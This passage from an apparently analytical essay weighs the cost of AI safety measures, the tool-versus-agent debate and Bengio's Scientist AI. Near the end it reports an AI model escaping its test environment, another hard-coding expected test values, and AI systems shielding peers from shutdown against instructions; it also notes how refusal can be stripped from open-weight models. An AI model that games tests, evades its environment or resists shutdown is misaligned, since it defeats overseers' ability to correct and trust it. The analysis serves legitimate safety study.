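| 20% more | 15 days | 26 days | 43 days |
| Twice as much | 59 days | 99 days | 163 days |
| Ten times as much | 195 days | 328 days | 543 days |

The longer delays are rough estimates because the formula assumes a steady rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of that rate from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A design that costs twice as much would be seven months behind at the slowest of these rates and five weeks behind at the fastest.

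A short delay is still a disadvantage, and waiting doesn't remove it. In a year the safe design will cost a thirteenth of what it does now, but so will its rival, and customers who buy on price will still find the safe one 20% more expensive.

However, a developer with a lead can use it to absorb the cost of safety. If it could offer every combination of score and price three months before its nearest rival, it could raise its costs by about 90% and still match that rival. With a lead of only a week, it could raise them by about 5%. The three-month lag that Raschka found for open-weight models is at best a rough guide to how much the leaders could raise their costs, because it measures scores and not prices, and a leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer.

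The formula also assumes that the cost of safety falls as fast as the cost of everything else. Suppose that a task takes $1 of computing and a safety check adds 20 cents. If the computing cost falls to 8 cents in a year while the check still costs 20 cents, perhaps because a person has to do it, the safe version goes from 1.2 times the cost of the unsafe one to 3.5 times. Christiano's S/U test rules out this kind of design because the cost of safety grows relative to the cost of the unsafe version.

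### What safety training does to a model

Most measurements of the safety tax concern fine-tuning, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Early results were fairly encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic found that modest steps to make models more helpful, honest and harmless didn't hurt the performance of large models.

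A year later, Long Ouyang and others at OpenAI reported a clearer loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked people to rank a model's answers, then trained it to produce the kind they preferred. The model did worse on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, although mixing some of its original training text into the new training undid most of the loss. Raters still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

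Later researchers found similar losses. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the first thorough study of the tax found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models was the best remedy. The survey defines the tax as one that safety training will "inevitably" impose.

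The most alarming figures come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusals to answer harmful questions. One version of the examples had a long chain of reasoning before each refusal, and the other had a short stock thought followed by a flat refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics, science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

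| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After long-form refusal training as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After short refusal training instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on the longer examples halved the harmful answers and removed about a third of the improvement in reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and make it safe afterwards.

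Their other results suggest that the loss of reasoning ability from safety training varies. On a test of PhD-level science, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point after training on the longer examples, though its share of harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test, and its share of harmful answers rose by one point.

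The training was also crude. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors and used only refusals, with no mathematics or science examples to maintain the model's skills. Training a model only on short, formulaic reasoning may well teach it to stop reasoning through problems.

Researchers have since tried to remove the loss by training more carefully. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes first teaching the model to reason about safety, choosing training examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewarding behaviour that a program can check.

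Several 2026 results show small losses in capability. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a safety method on four small models with five general benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. Changes on the other four benchmarks ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3, averaging a loss of about 0.6. *Thomson* (2026) describes retraining two models to change their alignment. Their scores on the intended behaviour rose by roughly 75 points, and their average over 18 capability tests stayed within a point of the original. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points.

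Developers can also work on safety earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the material that a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It counts the difficulty of adopting a method as part of the tax, and adding text requires no new algorithm or type of model. Ease of adoption matters when developers compete, because a developer in a hurry may reject a method that does no harm to capabilities if using it means rebuilding the training process.

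The evidence therefore doesn't support the survey's "inevitably". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which would be surprising if good reasoning and safety always conflicted. But OpenAI made two of the three, so the ranking may partly reflect that company's effort on safety.

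Some of the figures may be low because the safety training changes little in the model. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. Such training would also be easy to undo. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) relies on this to study what safety costs in different languages. To get unsafe versions of four large open models for comparison, it removes a single pattern linked to refusal from each model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, and it leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

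### Safeguards outside the model

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and add filters around it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, mainly to stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They are designed to block jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard without finding one trick that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power than an unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, a difference that was not statistically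 significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company further reduced the computing its classifiers need. Checking each question together with its answer cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but required 50% more computing. The engineers then added a check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sent only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifiers. The final system adds about 1% to the computing required, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability.

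At the average rate of price decline, the fall from 23.7% to 1% shortens the equivalent delay from a month to a day and a half. This is a good example of Christiano's second response, because the cheaper system is also harder to break. But these classifiers guard against people who misuse AI, so they provide little evidence about the cost of preventing a model from pursuing harmful goals of its own.

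Other filters still reduce performance substantially. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters but different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Those safeguards hand suspicious work to a weaker model, and every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests did so against that model.

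Customers press developers to loosen such filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the newly allowed requests are harmless, Anthropic has reduced the burden on users with little loss of safety, but if some are dangerous, it has given up some protection. The number of blocked requests is the same either way, so outsiders can easily mistake a loss of safety for an improvement in efficiency.

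### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filters don't protect an open-weight model, because a user who runs it privately can leave them out. Moonshot instead tried to limit what its model Kimi K3.1 Pro learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability grew during training, though nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

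Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 33.3% for the previous Kimi K3.

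The model remained commercially strong. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On 3 December it led all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison with a score of 337, against 323 for the best American open-weight model and 368 for the leading closed model. Moonshot hasn't published general scores for the unfiltered version, so the filtering may have lowered the model's scores, but not enough to lose its lead among open-weight models.

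This counts against the idea that any voluntary restraint makes a developer uncompetitive. It is weaker evidence that developers can make their models substantially safer and stay competitive, because Moonshot gave up so little. Further training had raised the hacking score by 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by fewer than 10. Lowering it much further might have required Moonshot to drop coding material that customers value.

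Rival models also limited how much good the cuts could do. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted a better hacking tool than the released Kimi could download that instead. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid making freely available models more dangerous than the best closed ones already were, and it left limiting hacking ability more generally to others.

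### Whether safety can pay for itself

The safety tax may even be negative, because customers will pay for some of the things that make AI safer, and competition pushes developers to provide them. A company that lets an AI handle its accounts wants accurate figures and a system that follows instructions. People in OpenAI's 2022 experiment preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a much larger one without that training. Moonshot advertised a fall in false claims from 23.4% to 8.3% on its own stress test, presumably because buyers care about accuracy.

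Developers may also get some safety as a by-product of other training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) looks at whether a model's written reasoning reveals more about how it reaches its answers after training on problems with checkable solutions. This property, called monitorability, would be useful to people who supervise AI. But its link with capability was weak and inconsistent. In one small model, monitorability in mathematics rose with mathematical ability, while in another it fell. A developer that trains only for performance may therefore not get this benefit.

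Buyers pay for reliability when they can see it and benefit from it themselves. A filter that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen protects other people, while buyers notice only the harmless questions it blocks by mistake. Buyers also cannot easily judge how a model would behave in situations nobody has tested.

When a safety measure improves sales, developers adopt it as an ordinary product improvement, so the measures still in dispute are mostly those that customers won't pay for. The tax could therefore be negative on average and still be high for the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe. The third step of the argument requires only that it be high for those precautions.

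### The unknown cost of a different design

All of these measurements compare a standard model with nearly the same model plus a safeguard. They give little idea of what it would cost to build a different kind of AI, such as one that has no goals of its own or never acts without a person. Nobody has trained a leading standard model and a fundamentally different one with the same money, data and engineering effort.

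Being late could be the largest part of that cost. Developers have spent years improving the standard design, along with the chips and software that run it, and a new design might need years to catch up. Even a short delay would mean a large difference in cost. If a new design followed the same path as the standard one but a year behind, it would cost 13 times as much to reach the same score on any given day. Two years behind, it would cost 169 times as much, and few customers would pay that much more for safety. Roodman and Bye compare a two-year fall in cost of that size to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296.

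A small prototype wouldn't settle the question either. Jensen and colleagues' model suggests that safety may get more expensive as systems become more capable, so a design that costs 5% more in a small test might cost twice as much at the capability level where safety matters most. The cost could also fall, as it did when engineers found cheaper ways to run Anthropic's classifiers.

Some different designs would avoid most of the delay by reusing what developers have already built. A developer could take a standard trained model and restrict what it is allowed to do. The main disadvantage would then be that the restricted system could no longer do some work by itself.

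## Whether AI could be limited to giving answers

Tool AI is the best-known proposal for restricting a capable system in this way. It became prominent in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a charity that worked on AI risk. The institute wanted to find a way to give a superhuman AI goals that matched humanity's. Karnofsky (2012) estimated a more than 90% chance that such an AI would end in disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked tool AI, which he considered safer.

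His example was Google Maps. The program scores each possible route by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't have the goal of getting the driver to a destination, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver into following its advice.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given existing data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well, while an agent carries it out. He believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and probably in a future general AI as well. If so, they could leave out the execution.

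Some people objected to Karnofsky's proposal because a tool must gather data to score its options, and gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given. It might have a few safe, fixed ways of getting more, such as sending queries to Google, and otherwise it would explain to people what further data would help and why. He also said people could let the tool skip particular reviews once experience showed that the steps under review worked as intended. This is a larger concession than it looks, because a tool gradually becomes an agent if its owners drop one review after another, even if nobody decides to build an agent.

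Karnofsky had also heard the argument that competition would lead people to build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of rival teams. He didn't deny it, but replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, because applying them would slow the project down. The right response, he said, was therefore security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. His case for tool AI thus relied on some form of enforcement against people who preferred agents, rather than on tool AI winning in the market. This is broadly consistent with the sixth step of the argument.

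### People as the slow step

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, first published in 2016. Gwern argues that agents will be both more commercially successful and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about products is that people slow everything down. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people's review takes a share h of the original time, and AI makes the rest k times faster, then

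speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Suppose that fixing a payment fault takes ten hours, and an engineer spends five of them checking and approving the repair. If AI does the other five hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes three minutes, but the engineer still needs five hours, so the whole job is only 1.98 times faster. If checking and approval took one of the ten hours instead, the job would be 9.2 times faster.

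| Share of the original time spent on review | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 |

If review takes a fraction h of the original time, keeping it limits the speed-up to 1/h, however good the AI gets. That limit is 2 when review takes half the time and 10 when it takes a tenth. The gain from dropping review also grows as the AI improves. When review takes a tenth of the original time, dropping it would make the job about twice as fast if the AI does its part 10 times faster than before, and about 12 times as fast if the AI does it 100 times faster. A company might therefore have good reason to keep its reviewers this year but feel much more pressure to drop them next year.

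High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is an extreme case. Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each trade, the firm could never more than double its speed while keeping the overseer, and faster rivals would take its profits. Without an overseer, losses can mount too quickly for staff to stop them, as they did in 2012 when faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million.

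Another reason to remove people, besides speed, is that reviewers who can't judge the machine's work add errors without adding safety. An example is "advanced chess", in which human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings before the game.

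Chess favours the machine more than most work does, because the rules are fixed and the program has all the relevant information. An engineer reviewing a payment repair may know about a customer's contract or a planned change that nobody told the AI about. How useful review is therefore depends on how much relevant information people have that the AI lacks, which varies widely between jobs and will probably shrink.

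Amdahl's law also assumes that a person checks every job. If the engineer in the first example reviewed only the riskiest tenth of the repairs, spending five hours on each, the average repair would be about 18 times faster than before, compared with 1.98 times when the engineer reviewed them all. A company can also run many jobs side by side, so the AI is never idle while it waits for approval. The company would still have to pay the reviewers, and their wages wouldn't fall 13-fold a year. But these delays and wages are mainly a reason not to check everything, and people could still make the few decisions where a mistake would be very expensive.

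Tool AI in Karnofsky's sense can't use that room, since a person has to carry out every action. Gwern also thinks it isn't what customers most want; for example, they would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. He accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow the adoption of agents or stop it in places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue everywhere, on states as well as companies. According to Gwern, American military officials had fervently insisted that they would never use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

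### Choosing what to learn

Gwern considers his other argument more important. Even a customer who wants only answers may get better ones from an agent, because a system that can choose its data, computation and experiments will learn more from the same resources.

Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If the tests are at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand before one is likely to fall within a degree of the answer on either side. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range with each result. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than 1. In toy problems of this kind, choosing the tests makes the number needed grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error.

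Real systems also gain from acting. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which produced positions that no human game contained. In Gwern's more extreme example, a record of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study the record would have none to learn from. A system that can try a movement and adjust it will eventually learn to grip.

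These examples are persuasive evidence about learning, but only some of them are evidence against tool AI. Much of Gwern's list consists of choices made inside the computer. Neural networks can give more weight to some parts of an input, spend longer on hard problems, and pick which examples to train on. Other programs can choose a network's size and settings. A system could do all of this and still do nothing in the world except display advice. AlphaGo's practice games were also simulations that affected nobody.

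In the search for the failing temperature, too, the saving comes from choosing the tests well, no matter who runs them. A tool could recommend 500 degrees, wait for a technician to run the test, and then recommend the next temperature. It would need the technician ten times and would learn exactly as much as an agent. If a problem needed ten million small experiments, the technician would become the slow step and Amdahl's law would apply again. So for work in the outside world, Gwern's argument about intelligence largely becomes his argument about speed.

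Gwern would reply that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings. Even Google Maps changes traffic, because so many drivers follow its directions, and it can congest a road by sending them all down it. This is a fair criticism of the idea that tools are harmless. Gwern also notes that a tool's summary might leave out a plan's main drawback, and that users check less as they come to trust a system. A tool with a powerful search inside it could do a lot of damage through people who follow its advice. These risks reduce the safety a customer gains by accepting a slower system, though they don't make the tool less intelligent than an agent.

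### A proof that agents can't do worse

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, as a tool does, and it can do better by taking other actions when they help.

If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, G is the larger set open to an agent, and V(s) is how well strategy s performs, the proof amounts to

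max V(s) over G ≥ max V(s) over T,

which is true whenever G contains T. Nobody can do worse by having more options, provided they pick the best one.

Training doesn't always find the best one. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it must operate long enough to make up for what it loses while trying things out. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 trials. A tool with two possible responses can try each 500 times, which typically measures each one's success rate to within about 2 percentage points. An agent with 100 possible responses and actions can try each only ten times if it divides the trials evenly, and its estimates will typically be off by about 16 points. It could easily settle on a poor action that happened to do well in its ten trials. A cleverer agent would divide its trials less evenly, but extra options would still use up data.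 Gwern accepts that agents may need more data and much more computing to train, and expects them to outperform tools eventually.

The proof also compares only ability, so it can't show which kind of AI is better to build. Suppose a tool earns its owner 100 a year and an agent earns 130, but the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs 10,000. The accidents cost 100 a year on average, so the agent is worth only 30 a year overall, compared with 100 for the tool. But if the owner has to pay only 1,000 of the damage and other people bear the rest, the agent is worth 120 a year to the owner. The owner will then choose the agent, so the market can favor it even though everyone together would be better off with the tool.

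One way to save the proof is to count harm as part of V. The inequality still holds, and the best possible agent would decline every action that was too dangerous. But a developer could rely on this only if training reliably produced an agent that declined at the right times, and Karnofsky proposed tool AI because he doubted that anyone could do that. A system that can't install repairs won't install a dangerous one even if its training went badly, whereas a system that can install them has to judge correctly when not to.

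### Efficient but not inevitable

Some people have thought, for mathematical reasons, that advanced AI must pursue goals. Coherence arguments show that if someone's preferences break certain rules of consistency, others can exploit that person, for example through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off. Those who hold this view infer that a superintelligent system would obey the rules, and would therefore act as if it were maximising a single measure of success.

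Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected this inference in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Coherence arguments apply to systems that already have preferences, but they do not show that a system must have any. A programmer can write a program that chooses actions without rating their consequences, and Shah saw no reason why an intelligent program could not work the same way. He still thought that advanced AI would probably pursue goals by default, because that is economically efficient. But developers who would choose such a design for its efficiency could instead choose a safer one that is efficient enough, so he thought researchers should look for one.

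Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly separates what developers can build from what they have reason to build. One premise of his argument is that AI able to make and carry out plans will become feasible, and another is that there will be strong incentives to build it. He discusses three sources of these incentives or pressures: planning systems are useful, available techniques may favour them, and planning may emerge as a by-product of sophistication. Only usefulness is strictly about customers. If planning emerged as a by-product, even a developer with no competitors might fail to build a pure tool.

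Shah suggested several alternatives, and some of them can act. One would follow instructions with common sense, so it wouldn't resist a new instruction in order to finish the old one. Another would let people correct it. A third would divide a large project among many limited services. One service might spend an hour making a plan and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step, and neither would pursue anything beyond its hour. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would explain the world without having goals in it, is another alternative. These designs would give up less than tool AI does, because they could do useful work without a person carrying out every step.

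Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, was less hopeful in a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. He wrote that a system that pursues goals is efficient "for free", while an alternative has to be made both efficient and safe. Competition might push developers to make the alternative more efficient until it was close to a goal-directed agent anyway. For example, a company might extend the services' time limit from an hour to a day, and then let them pass on notes about long-term plans. Each change would improve the product, but together they could remove the limit that made it safe.

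Shah replied that having some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient. People might still build it because they underestimated the chance or were racing. But if researchers could convince the relevant people that the danger was significant, an alternative wouldn't have to match goal-directed agents in every other respect. He still called Wei Dai's point a significant reason to change his estimate.

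His reply works best when a single buyer or developer bears most of the damage. A bank has good reason to avoid an agent that might empty its accounts, but competing developers are restrained much less by fear of a catastrophe that would hurt everybody, as in Gan's model. Convincing people of the danger would also require evidence they accept, and those with the most to gain from agents are likely to be the hardest to convince.

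Wei Dai's argument also has a gap. Competition favours systems that reliably finish the jobs people give them, which isn't the same as favouring systems with lasting aims of their own. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes this point about the word "goal-directed", which has several meanings, and the kind of goal-directedness that economic pressure favours may not be the kind that would make an AI dangerous. A customer who pays for overnight repairs has no use for an AI that also tries to stop anybody replacing it. If developers can build reliable agents without giving them lasting aims, competition could push developers towards agents and still leave open whether those agents have such aims, which is the most important property. Whether developers can do this is a technical question that the argument about competition doesn't settle.

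### Most of the intelligence without the agency

Barak (2023), a computer scientist at Harvard, suggested in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* that models such as GPT add intelligence to an agent much as a forklift adds strength to its driver. The driver can lift more than the world's strongest athletes, though the forklift has no plans of its own. Developers spend most of their computing power training a model to predict how a piece of text continues. The resulting predictor can help with almost any problem, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

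In the comments on Gwern's essay, Barak accepted that people would build agents and that these would be useful. He claimed only that most of the computing would go into the predictor they were built on. Training on a fixed body of text allows trillions of small corrections, which would be impossible if the system had to act and wait for a result each time. He estimated that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing, with a small amount of further training and instructions added.

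The models that made AI useful for general work in the early 2020s pose a serious challenge to Gwern's argument about intelligence, because they learned mostly from text they had no part in choosing and ran no experiments. Gwern answers that people wrote the text, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate the plans and decisions of the agents who wrote it. He was struck by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent. In his view, a model trained this way already has agency in it, even if it is meant to be only a tool.

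Barak's figure also gives a reason to doubt that AI would stay a tool. If the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing, turning it into an agent accounts for 0.1%. A rival that had spent a billion dollars on a predictor could turn it into an agent for about a million more. Kokotajlo commented on Barak's post that a predictor can very easily become an agent, and that competition gives people an incentive to make it one. With an open-weight model, users can make the change themselves.

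The figure has probably fallen since 2023, as developers have put much more computing into training models by trial and error. But developers can still build the predictor first and decide later what to let it do. They don't have to choose between a tool and an agent at the start, when changing plans would be expensive for them and easy for rivals to exploit. A developer can withdraw an agent that turns out to be dangerous without losing most of its investment, and it can quickly drop its restrictions if customers start to leave.

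### What developers have built

Karnofsky expected general AI to work as a tool by default, as almost all software then seemed to him to do. For a few years, chatbots fitted that picture well, answering questions and drafting text while people decided what to do with the results. This is weak evidence that developers were holding back from building agents, because they did not yet know how to make good ones. Enthusiasts connected GPT-4 to other software within weeks of its release, in projects such as AutoGPT, but these early agents mostly worked badly.

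Developers changed course as soon as agents began to work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the industry's goal as AI that can take a general instruction, such as making a million dollars on a retail website, and then make and carry out a complex plan. The industry called 2025 "the year of agents". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects similar statements from that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce", Microsoft devoted its developer conference to agents, and xAI and Google advertised their own. By September 2026, Google wanted Gemini to move beyond answers and get things done for its users, according to *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026).

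This supports Gwern's economic argument. Several companies that disagree about much else moved in the same direction within about a year, and customers and investors wanted them to. It doesn't show that staying out was impossible, because none of the leading companies tried. It also gives little support to his argument about intelligence, since a company would make the same move if agents were no more intelligent than tools but saved people time.

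Agents and tools now often share the same underlying model and differ in the software that people connect to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such connections, sorts them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. A connection for reading files gives a model information, while one that can click a mouse lets it do almost anything a person could do at a computer. Limiting AI to answers is still technically simple in most cases, because the owner can leave out the connections that let it act. This is close to the separation Karnofsky described. Programmers can make it, as he said, but he was wrong to expect that most of them would want to.

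*Aren't AIs just tools?* questions whether developers have even this much control, arguing that AI becomes more like an agent as training makes it more effective, whatever its developers intend. In one test, OpenAI's o1 found a way out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. These cases show that developers can't fully control how an agent behaves. They are weaker evidence that a tool will turn into an agent, because both models were working with software that let them act. A model that can only output text could still mislead its reader, but it couldn't alter test files.

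People still do much of the work inside the laboratories. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Amdahl's law suggests a possible reason. If every change used to take an engineer the same amount of time, and 12% now take none, engineers can make only about 1.14 times as many changes, unless AI also saves them time on the other 88%. It surely saves them some, and "steer" could mean anything from a day's work to one short instruction, so the 88% figure is a poor measure of how much people contribute.

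The 88% figure counts against a simple version of Gwern's prediction, in which competition quickly removes people wherever AI can do most of the work. One of the world's best-funded developers, under heavy pressure from rivals, still involves people in most changes to its own software. But the figure doesn't support tool AI either. Karnofsky's rule would require a person to carry out every change, while at this developer AI writes most of the code and makes some changes with no human help. The figure fits best with the middle course, in which people direct agents and check some of their work.

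A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more favourable account of AI's part in the work. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. If he is right, this is some of the best evidence for Gwern's argument about intelligence. Gwern predicted in 2016 that systems able to choose network designs, settings and training data would pull ahead. In principle, an AI that only gives advice could still fill this role, with engineers running the experiments it recommends. But each experiment would then have to wait for a person, and a laboratory that released four models in five weeks is unlikely to accept many such delays.

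*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said people would keep oversight of the process. Google gives up little by keeping this promise now, because its engineers still catch mistakes and supply ideas that the AI lacks. A company with no interest in safety would keep its engineers involved too. Google will give up much more once AI makes changes as well alone as with a person's help. If Google or another leading developer still keeps human review then, and doesn't lose its place to rivals that have dropped it, that will be much stronger evidence that a developer can choose to keep people in control than the 88% is.

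## Scientist AI as a safe design meant to compete

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, hopes Scientist AI can do the work of an agent while keeping much of the safety of a tool. Its core would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, but he now plans to build agents from that core. He expects Scientist AI to cost about as much as ordinary AI and perhaps to perform better. If he is right, developers could adopt it without any agreement among themselves. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

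### Telling claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns to predict text, so it tends to answer a question with what a person might write, which may be mistaken or dishonest. The core of Scientist AI, called the predictor, would instead receive a statement about the world and return the probability that it is true.

Bengio described the training in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Developers would use the same raw data as for other models but label it differently. They would turn most sentences into records that somebody made a claim, with the source and date where known. They would put a much smaller set in a separate form reserved for facts, such as proven theorems, program outputs and scientific measurements.

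The model then has to explain these records. For each claim somebody makes, it must estimate the probability that the claim is true and look for other explanations of why the person made it, such as their motives or culture. Bengio gives the example of the claim that the Earth is flat. However many people repeat it, a shared false belief can explain their words better than a flat Earth would, because it fits everything else the model has learned about the planet.

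Suppose the model gives some other claim a 10% chance of being true, and then finds that many people repeat it. If the chance of so much repetition is 90% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the rules of probability give

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14.

The repetition raises the estimate only from 10% to 14%, because people would probably have repeated the claim anyway. A full calculation of this kind starts from a broad set of possible explanations and updates on all the data. The result is called the Bayesian posterior. No computer could calculate it exactly for every statement, so the predictor learns to approximate it.

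For harder questions, a component called the explainer would propose statements that might be relevant to the answer, much as a scientist proposes hypotheses. The predictor would rate each statement, and the system would average the results over several sets of statements. Users could read the statements to see what an answer was based on. Bengio also wants the system to estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it can refuse questions it would answer unreliably.

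The labels help only if the model learns what the factual form means and applies that meaning everywhere. Nearly all the facts that are certain come from mathematics, programming and science, while many important questions concern people and politics. A model might learn that the factual form means what a careful textbook would say, which would work in mathematics but repeat the textbook's biases elsewhere. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should favour true explanations because a single fact can account for many people's claims, but they treat this as an assumption to test experimentally. They also specify what the labelling must achieve, but not how software would do it.

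Even a model that had learned the right meaning could contain knowledge missing from its stated explanations. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) accepts this, and argues that the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. Withholding does less harm if the system blocks whatever it is unsure about, though customers would soon tire of a system that blocked too much.

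### Why it should have no goals

Bengio thinks present training gives AI goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. He points to experiments in which AI systems protected other AIs from shutdown, against their instructions. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this peer preservation and suggests that imitation could explain it, since the behavior doesn't seem to help with any goal a user has set. After training a model to imitate, developers reward it for pleasing people or finishing tasks, which can teach it to cheat the scoring or to seek things that would help with almost any task, such as staying switched on.

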